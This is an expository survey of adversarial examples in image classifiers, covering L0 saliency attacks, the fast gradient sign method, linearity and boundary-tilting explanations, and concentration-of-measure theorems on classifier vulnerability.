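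If everyone read an altered 3 as an 8, a classifier that did the same would not be making an error. To check how people read the altered digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits. They also identified about 90% of the digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed (112 pixels, the attack's limit), but only 71% of those with more changes.

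These results support the claim that most of the altered digits kept their original meaning. The typical attack changed 32 pixels, far below the limit. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites the same study as showing that nearly everyone could read the digits when fewer than 44 pixels had changed. But the drop from 95% to 90% suggests that some perturbations interfered with reading, and in those cases it is less clear that the network was wrong.

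Papernot and colleagues went further and wrote that people cannot perceive the perturbations. Their study didn't test this, because they asked people what an image showed, not whether it had been altered. White specks on a black background are easy to see. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) treats visibility as a general weakness of L0 attacks, which change individual pixels by large amounts.

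Human perception of an altered image depends on how strongly each pixel changes as well as how many change. In the 2015 study, people read the altered digits as accurately as the originals when the brightness of the chosen pixels changed by no more than 0.7, but their accuracy dropped to about 90% for changes of 1. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports that people began to notice a given pattern of changes only above a certain strength, so they were not responding only to the number of changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues found that gentler changes required more pixels, so the attacker faces a trade-off between the two.

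### Why the attack failed on large images

Searching pairs is practical for small images. A 784-pixel image of a digit has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which make about 11 billion pairs, and the attack must score them again after every change. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes the method as very slow for this reason.

Carlini and Wagner tried to run the attack on ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. They estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion. When they considered single values instead of pairs, the success rate fell dramatically, so they recorded the attack as failing on every image.

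That failure was not evidence that the network was robust. Carlini and Wagner attacked the same network, Inception v3, with an L0 method that works in the opposite direction. It first allows changes to every pixel and finds an adversarial example with a small L2 change. It then rules out changes to the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example. The attack succeeded on every photograph. With a randomly chosen target label, it changed 410 pixels on average, less than half a per cent of the image.

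It also needed fewer changes on MNIST, 16 pixels on average. The 2015 method needed 56 when Carlini and Wagner ran it on logits and 45 when they ran it on probabilities. These averages are higher than the 32 pixels reported in 2015, but the network was different and Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the number of changes. They also identified a weakness in using logits. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but the least likely label's logit by 15, the attack rejects the pixel. Yet that label has almost no probability, so the rise would usually not prevent the network from classifying the image as the target.

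Other researchers tried to make the original method faster or more flexible. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) considers only pairs that include one of the k most promising pixels. With k = 100, the image with 150,528 values would need about 15 million scores per step instead of 11 billion, and the paper reports a success rate comparable to the full search. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) drops the fixed target label and, in one version, lets the attack either brighten or darken pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how to drop the target by swapping the two maps. The attacker brightens the pixels that the darkening map would select for the original label, which lowers that label's output and raises the others.

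More recent attacks avoid searching for pairs altogether. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 adds almost 1 to this sum and a change of 0.01 adds about 0.09, while an unchanged value adds nothing. Because the sum has a gradient, the attack can adjust all the values at once, and after each step it resets the smallest changes to zero. It found an adversarial example for every image in the main tests. For half of the ImageNet photographs, changing five colour values or fewer fooled an ordinary network, ResNet-18, and the attack took about a second per image. On two MNIST networks adversarially trained against L2 and L∞ changes, the median number of pixels changed was 16 and 9. Any wrong label counted as a success in these attacks, which is an easier goal than the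 one set in 2015.

### The proposed distance and detector

Hardness requires running the attack first. Papernot and colleagues wanted to predict it from a single look at an image, and proposed the adversarial distance

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with S(x, t)[i] > 0) / n.

This is the share of pixels that the saliency map would reject at the first step. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the image is hard to turn into t. In the experiments, they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels, and the averages for 1,000 images roughly tracked the hardness of each pair of digits. They then suggested measuring the network's robustness by the smallest distance over all images and targets.

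The distance reflects the number of useful pixels but not how useful each one is. If a single pixel could change the label by itself and no other pixel helped, the distance would be 783/784, or about 0.999, and the image would look almost invulnerable. Gradient masking would also distort the distance. If the distance were calculated from the probabilities of a defensively distilled network, where most derivatives round to zero, it would be 1 for almost every image.

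The 2018 paper on global robustness evaluated L0 robustness with provable guarantees. Researchers more commonly run strong attacks and report how many changes each attack needs, as Cinà and colleagues do. These counts are upper bounds on the minimum number of changes, but each one comes with an actual adversarial example.

The detector proposed in 2015 was even simpler. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for their altered digits than for ordinary ones. A single white pixel on a black background differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, so it adds 4 to the sum. A pixel with a brightness of 0.1 would add only 0.04. How well this works therefore depends heavily on the kind of change, and Papernot and colleagues warned that it might not work in other settings.

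An attacker who knows about the cue can also try to suppress it. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) includes the same sum, averaged over the image, among the quantities it minimises when generating adversarial images. This was meant to make the images look more natural, but it would also help an attacker avoid the detector.

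Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018) developed the idea further in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*. Their system looks for small, isolated areas with extreme values and fills them in from the surrounding pixels. A second network then compares the original image with the repaired version and classifies it as tampered with or clean. On CIFAR-10, the system detected 99.7% of the images made with the 2015 attack, and the repair restored the correct label for 96.1% of them. Zuo and colleagues note that an earlier detector, feature squeezing, had failed against adaptive attacks, and report that theirs withstood the ones they tried. The system protects only against large changes to small, isolated areas, even if it also withstands other adaptive attacks.

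### The "limitations" in the title

The title of the 2015 paper refers to the limitations of deep learning, but the experiments cover only one small network and one set of simple digit images, and the changes to the images are visible, though the digits remain readable. Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why their method should do badly on larger networks, but it could not handle ImageNet. Later attacks showed that larger networks were vulnerable too.

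Changing only a few inputs was also more useful outside image recognition. Papernot and colleagues expected it to help in attacks on malware detectors, and Grosse and colleagues used the same greedy approach to attack detectors of Android malware.

Papernot and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to imperfect learning from finite training sets and to the near-linear behaviour of network components. They don't argue that the weakness is intrinsic to neural networks, and they treat better training as the likely remedy. In a preliminary test, they added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set, trained a new network and attacked it again. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, to about 90%, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%.

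They also pointed to the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can represent a function as accurately as desired. They inferred that resisting attacks depends mainly on training. The theorem suggests that a network close to the correct classifier exists, but it does not guarantee that training on a finite set of examples will find one.

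## Many small changes in a nearly linear model

Papernot and colleagues hoped that better training would remove most adversarial examples. Other researchers have called the vulnerability intrinsic, but "intrinsic" can mean four different claims.

- *The data claim.* The input space and the distribution of the data make every classifier for the task vulnerable. A single accurate and robust classifier would refute this.
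- *The family claim.* Every accurate classifier in a certain family, such as the linear ones, is vulnerable. Classifiers outside the family may not be.
- *The learning claim.* Robust classifiers exist, but no algorithm can find one with a realistic amount of data and computation.
- *The training claim.* The usual training methods produce vulnerable classifiers, although other methods could produce robust ones from the same data.

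If the data claim is true of a task, changing the network or its training cannot help, but if only the training claim is true, adversarial examples can be fixed and calling them "intrinsic" is misleading.

### Adding up small changes

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave an early and influential argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It has three premises.

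1. Digital images usually store brightness in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its answer because of differences that small.
2. In a linear model, many such differences can add up to a large change in the score.
3. Neural networks behave almost linearly, because engineers design them that way to make them easier to train.

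They conclude that near-linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

The second premise is simple to derive. A linear classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per pixel, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, each product is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches all these maxima at once by setting δᵢ = ε · sgn(wᵢ), so the largest possible shift is

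ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. If the average size of a weight is m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the input dimension n, although no single pixel changes by more than before.

Suppose a digit classifier has 784 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. The attacker can then shift the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. If the attacker instead brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the ±0.01 contributions would cancel. Their sum would typically be about 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, 28 times smaller.

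Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 3 gives 0.95. A random shift of 0.28 can lower that only to 0.94, while the chosen perturbation lowers it to 0.008. The attacker would have somewhat less freedom with a real digit, because most pixels are already fully black or white and can change in only one direction. If this ruled out half the useful changes, the shift would be 3.92, which is still enough to change the label.

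### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights to follow, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss J at the current image x with label y:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one gradient calculation. For logistic regression, it finds the most damaging perturbation within the L∞ budget. For a deep network, how well it works depends on whether the loss keeps rising at roughly the same rate across the whole step.

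Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on several models. One was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Another was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear because it gives high-confidence labels only near certain points in the input space.

| Model | Images | ε | Error on altered images (%) | Average confidence in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
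| Logistic regression, 3 or 7 | MNIST | 0.25 | 99 | – |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15 | 96.6 |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4 | 1.2 |

The logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits. An ε of 0.25 is far above the 1/255 in the first premise, but Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. They also used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph.

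Several other results fit the linear account. As ε varied for one digit, the logits changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Training on images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel hardly helped, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial images, depending on the type of noise. Random noise rarely moves an image far in the adversarial direction, so a network learns little about that direction from it. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks didn't help much either. The error rate was still 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group.

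The linear account also explains transfer. If models trained on the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with another's. When the maxout network and the softmax regression both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and the RBF network both misclassified one, their labels matched only 54.3% of the time.

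Fooling images are also consistent with the linear explanation, because a linear score can become extreme far from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed the MNIST models random noise, with no search or evolution. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of these inputs, the softmax regression for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

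The factor of 28 in the digit example is the square root of the input dimension. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that a similar factor applies to many classifiers when perturbations are measured by their L2 norm.

Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies at a distance r from an image. The shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary. Moving a distance t at an angle θ to the perpendicular changes the distance to the boundary by only t·|cos θ|. For a random direction in n dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n, so random noise must have a length of about √n · r to change the label. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388.

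The theorem also covers an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation of about √(n/m) · r, which falls to about 10r when m is just 1% of n. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated a related attack by hiding faint combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, which a network then classified as a pineapple.

For a curved boundary, the result needs a condition. Consider the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest radius of any such ball, over both sides and all points of the boundary. It is zero for a flat boundary. The condition is

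κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/n),

where ζ is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds or more. With m = n/100, every ball must have a radius of at least about 500r. For purely random noise in 150,528 dimensions, the required radius exceeds 750,000r, so the boundary must be almost perfectly flat.

To test the formula, Fawzi and colleagues measured perturbations for 1,000 images on each of four combinations of network and dataset. With m = n/100, the average was between 1.04 and 1.10 times the predicted value. Individual results varied more on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight. Two-dimensional slices of the boundaries looked almost flat, but the researchers didn't measure the curvature itself, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The systematic tests stopped at 1% of the dimensions, so they support the formula for partly random noise better than for purely random noise.

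The formula explains why networks can withstand heavy random noise and still fail after a small chosen change, but not why r is small. Moving the boundary ten times further away would leave the ratio the same and make the classifier ten times more robust to both kinds of perturbation.

### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument from dimension overlooks growth in the score itself. More pixels let an attacker shift the score further, but they also make the score larger, because w·x is a sum over the same pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes, both quantities grow in proportion to the number of pixels, n, and their ratio stays the same.

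They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the input dimension by 51. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, that is 0.16 per pixel on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, so the extra dimensions made almost no difference to the size of the change needed per pixel.

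The smallest change per pixel that brings a linear score to zero, ignoring the limits on brightness, is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

The effect of n on the necessary change per pixel depends on how well the weights match the images. If most pixels push the score towards the correct label, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to n, so the necessary change does not shrink. If the pixels' contributions mostly cancel, as they would with random weights, the numerator grows only in proportion to √n, and the necessary change shrinks as 1/√n.

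Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class gave weights near 0 to the left half and near 1 to the right half, and it made no errors on new images. To change the label, an attacker must alter the 5,000 pixels on the right by about 0.5 on average. This turns the right half grey, and a person would also find the image ambiguous. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

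The example of logistic regression on MNIST also doesn't show why a much more sophisticated network fails on much smaller changes. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see, and Tanay and Griffin found that they look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and resemble noise.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can separate the images correctly and still pass very close to all of them.

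For example, let each input have two values, u and v. One class has u = 1, the other has u = −1, and v is always 0. The boundary

u cos θ + v sin θ = 0

classifies every input correctly for any angle θ from 0° up to, but not including, 90°. The distance from an input to the boundary is cos θ, which is 1 at 0°, 0.5 at 60° and only 0.02 at 89°. Tilting the boundary has no effect on accuracy, but it lets an attacker succeed with a tiny change to v, a value that never varies in real data. If the weights are scaled to keep the scores of real inputs the same, they are (1, tan θ). The tilt thus increases the norm of the weights without increasing the score.

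Tilting a classifier's decision boundary toward a direction in which the data vary little can have little effect on accuracy. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary toward the low-variance direction, from 9° to 81°, changes the predicted labels of only 0.2% of inputs.

They suggest that training tilts the boundary when it overfits, fitting accidents of the training set. To test this, they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. No linear classifier can get below 2.5% error on new images of this kind, because half of the noise images will fall on the wrong side. With regularisation, which discourages large weights, the support vector machine's boundary tilted by about 3° from the boundary of a classifier that compares an image with the average of each class.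 Without regularisation, it tilted by 87° and fitted every training image, including the noise. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations then fooled it, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. Both support vector machines were linear and had the same inputs, so the difference came from training.

The same thing happened with 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation, the tilt rose from about 4° to 83°, and the error rate on new digits was lowest in between. Some tilt therefore improves accuracy, but any more only adds vulnerability. The effect of regularisation also depends on how the data are scaled before training. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data so that all directions had equal variance, the regularised classifier had an error rate of 1.5%, but a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

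These results explain strong adversarial examples in linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, and they say they do not know whether regularisation could fix it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilt in directions where the data hardly vary. This would help explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to real images.

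### Gradients and image size

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues kept the argument that vulnerability grows with dimension but corrected the rate. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average weight stays the same size as n grows. In practice, engineers initialize weights randomly, with a size proportional to 1/√n, to keep the signal from exploding or vanishing as it passes through the layers.

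A single neuron with n inputs of size about 1 and random weights of size 1/√n typically has an output of about 1, whatever n is. An attacker who changes every input by ε can shift the output by ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n. With ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.28 for 784 inputs and 3.9 for 150,528. The vulnerability grows with √n because the random weights are unrelated to the input.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended this calculation to deep networks. To a first approximation, a small L∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. They proved that with the usual starting weights, this norm grows as √n in both fully connected and convolutional networks, almost regardless of the number and arrangement of layers. The proof assumes ReLUs, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and doesn't cover residual connections,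 which carry a signal past some layers. Starting with much smaller weights would shrink the gradient but would also make deep networks impossible to train.

The theorem applies before training, so they ran experiments to see what happens after it. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew as √n and the larger images were easier to attack. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this trend, and removed it at high strength.

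Copying pixels adds no information and doesn't make the task harder. A classifier could average each block of copies back into a single pixel, and if no copy changes by more than ε, neither does the average. Such a classifier would be exactly as robust on the large images as on the small ones. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from how the networks learned, not from the data.

Tanay and Griffin found that vulnerability did not grow with image size, but this is compatible with the experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which the growth disappeared under strong regularisation. Tanay and Griffin had regularised their linear classifier enough to reduce its accuracy somewhat. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. They suggest that away from the training data a network may behave again as it did with its initial random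 weights.

### How linear networks are

All these calculations treat a network as linear near each image. This approximation works well when the allowed changes are small. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allowed changes of 0.5% of the brightness range, the average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever method they had used to train it.

The linear approximation works less well for larger perturbations. If the loss rose at a constant rate throughout the budget, an attack with many small steps would do little better than one big step. In the printing experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, at a budget of about 6% of the pixel range, many small steps fooled the network on somewhat more of the digital images than a single step did, so the linear approximation accounted for most of the attack's effect.

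*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) makes a stronger objection. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the networks tested, they lay in different regions, and moving in the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed more region boundaries than moving in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

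That conclusion seems too strong. A polygon with a thousand sides has many corners, but any short stretch of it is almost straight. An attacker cares about how much the slope changes between the image and the adversarial example, and the number of linear regions doesn't determine that. The evidence does rule out the idea that adversarial examples arise within a single linear region of the network.

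### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can prove more about untrained networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that for any given image x, nearly all such networks have a perturbation that changes their answer and has an L2 norm of about ‖x‖/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Following the gradient in sufficiently small steps finds this perturbation.

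The proof compares the size of the score with its slope. The image is scaled so that its length is √n, where n is the number of inputs. The score is then very likely to be no larger than about √(ln n), which is 2.6 for 784 inputs and 3.5 for 150,528. The slope stays above a fixed positive value everywhere within a distance proportional to √(ln n), because few of the strongly active neurons switch off over such a short distance. Following the slope that far takes the score past zero. Between the two input sizes, the length of the image grows from 28 to 388, so the perturbation becomes much smaller relative to the image.

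Other papers relax the restriction on shape. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step is enough for two-layer networks, even wide ones. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks of many shapes, provided the depth is fixed and the widths are not too unequal. It also partly answers the objection about linear regions. The gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly, but the paper proves that a random network is very close to linear in a relatively large ball around the input, and closer still if its layers are wide. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the work to convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition.

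Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem holds for any input distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these cases the most interesting, because people solve the same tasks without being fooled. The theorem is therefore about the network and does not support the data claim.

The theorem is also about random networks, which have learned no task and whose inputs have no true labels, so "adversarial" here can mean only that the prediction changes. Daniely and Schacham added a small experiment with networks of two to eight layers trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28 and found adversarial examples for most of them at a distance of a few units. That matches the theory, but the theorem allows for rare robust networks, which ordinary training is not designed to find.

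### The claim that survives

The half-black and half-white images show that a high-dimensional task can have a robust linear classifier, and the enlarged CIFAR-10 images show that networks can become more vulnerable without the task becoming harder. Linearity therefore does not support the claim about the data, which requires an argument about the inputs themselves, such as one based on concentration of measure.

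The family claim is partly true of linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear score cannot stay constant around every training image and also assign different labels to different images. How much this matters depends on the task. When the task is to tell 3s from 7s, the most accurate linear classifier is more tilted than the most robust one, so no linear classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust.

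Goodfellow and colleagues' own paper gives reasons to doubt their suggestion that, for deep networks, "the model families we use are intrinsically flawed". A network with a hidden layer can represent functions that are flat around each training image. Under their one-step attack, a maxout network with ordinary training had an error rate of 89.4%, while a somewhat larger network from the same family had an error rate of 17.9% after adversarial training. A stronger attack would have found more errors in both. Switching to other model families was less successful. RBF networks had little confidence in their mistakes but generalised poorly, and deep networks with enough RBF nonlinearity to resist attack failed to fit even their training data.

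The training claim holds up best, because random starting weights give a network large gradients, ordinary training has no term that penalises them, and regularisation can shrink them without changing the type of network. But when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, accuracy began to fall at about the point where the effect of image size disappeared, and many successful perturbations were still invisible at that point. They doubted that adjustments to existing architectures would be enough. If no practical method can avoid that loss of accuracy, the learning claim is also true, but we cannot tell from linearity alone whether such a method exists.

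The explanation is still disputed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists local linearity and the position of the decision boundary among several proposed mechanisms, but describes the origins of adversarial examples as mysterious.

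## Theorems that bind any classifier

A proof that a task itself makes classifiers vulnerable must cover every classifier, whatever its design or training. Several groups published such proofs in 2018. The proofs all use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and assume something about how the inputs are distributed in such a space.

### Concentration of measure

In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, the points whose height is within 0.1 of the equator make up 10% of the surface. In n dimensions, a point's height is one of n coordinates whose squares must add up to 1, so it is typically small. The height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√n. About 97% of the surface therefore lies within 0.1 of the equator in 500 dimensions, and all but about three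 points in a hundred million do in 3,072 dimensions.

If we paint the southern half of the sphere, most unpainted points lie just above the equator, close to the paint. Any other way of painting half the surface leaves the unpainted points at least as close, because scattered patches have a longer border. This is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the result that a ball has the smallest surface area of all bodies with the same volume.

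The general definition needs only a distance and a probability μ. For a set E, let E_b be all the points within distance b of E. The concentration function is

α(b) = 1 − inf{μ(E_b) : μ(E) ≥ 1/2},

the largest share of the probability that can lie further than b from a set holding half of it. A space is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero even when b is small compared with typical distances. For the unit sphere, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the bound

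α(b) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)b²/2),

with distance measured along the surface. In 500 dimensions and with b = 0.1, this is about 5%, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart in a straight line.

### Noise and the nearest error

Noise added to a single image gives the simplest application. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a correctly classified image x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. They assume that the noise leaves the true label unchanged. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the error region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, the distance from x to the nearest error is

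d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 away. The input dimension doesn't appear in the formula, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable. The length of the whole noise vector, however, is about σ√n.

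| Input dimension | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

If noise of length 38.8 causes an error once in a hundred tries on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, there is also an error 167 times closer.

This result depends on the error region being a half-space. Suppose the classifier instead errs on every point more than 38.96 from x. The length of the noise varies by only about 0.07 around 38.8, so about 1% of noisy copies would still be errors, but the nearest error to x itself would be 38.96 away. For error regions of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and it does not bound the distance from x itself. In this example, a typical noisy copy is about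 0.16 from an error.

Ford and colleagues therefore tested whether trained networks match the half-space prediction. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level σ that causes a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. An ImageNet network labeled one photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time under noise with σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024, so the prediction can be far off for a single image when any error counts.

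On this account, adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as we would expect from a network's errors in noise, but it is still unclear why the network makes those errors. These errors are hard to remove. After training on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, a network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

The link also makes it possible to check a defence without gradients, by measuring its accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences already known to mask their gradients, and none improved accuracy in noise. But the check can miss a real improvement. An adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise, because its error region doesn't resemble a half-space.

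### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as "Adversarial Spheres", introduces a task in which every true label is known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere it is on. Checking whether the point's distance from the origin exceeds 1.15 solves the task perfectly.

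"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell apart two concentric spheres. It made no errors on 20 million test points. The attack used PGD but moved the point back to its own sphere after every step, which kept the true label fixed. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

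A simpler network shows how such rare errors can lie so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It is right everywhere on both spheres only if each of the 500 coefficients αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points it learned a perfect solution. With one million it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 coefficients were out of range. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum comes out near the average coefficient and the mistakes cancel. An attacker on the inner sphere can shift the length onto coordinates whose coefficients are above 1 until the sum exceeds 1.

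More training could introduce adversarial examples even while it lowered the average loss. Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution, and after 1,000 training steps it had adversarial examples again.

Their theorem concerns any classifier that gets a share μ(E) of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

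Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality. Among error regions of a given size, a cap around a pole has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at height 0.98, near the pole. In 500 dimensions it starts at height 0.10, near the equator, so most of the sphere is close to the cap. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million would raise the limit on the average distance to an error only from 0.10 to 0.23.

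Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to this limit. The networks were therefore almost as robust as geometry allows at their error rates, and only greater accuracy could make them much more robust.

The theorem places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors. Comparing a point's length with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and no change smaller than 0.15 can alter the result. The data claim is therefore false for this task, even though ordinary training in 500 dimensions produced a vulnerable network. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier from the distances between points, which are typically 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. Small perturbations hardly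 change these distances.

### Any classifier with some errors

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends this argument to every concentrated space, using the error-region definition. If the error region's probability exceeds α(b₁), an attacker with a budget of b₁ can reach an error from more than half of all inputs, and one with a budget of b₁ + b₂ can do so from at least 1 − α(b₂) of them.

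Suppose the first statement were false, so that the inputs further than b₁ from every error held at least half the probability. All but α(b₁) of the space would then lie within b₁ of these inputs. The errors hold more than α(b₁), so at least one error would lie within b₁ of an input that is supposed to be further away, which is a contradiction. The inputs within b₁ of an error therefore hold more than half the probability, and expanding this set by b₂ covers all but α(b₂) of the space.

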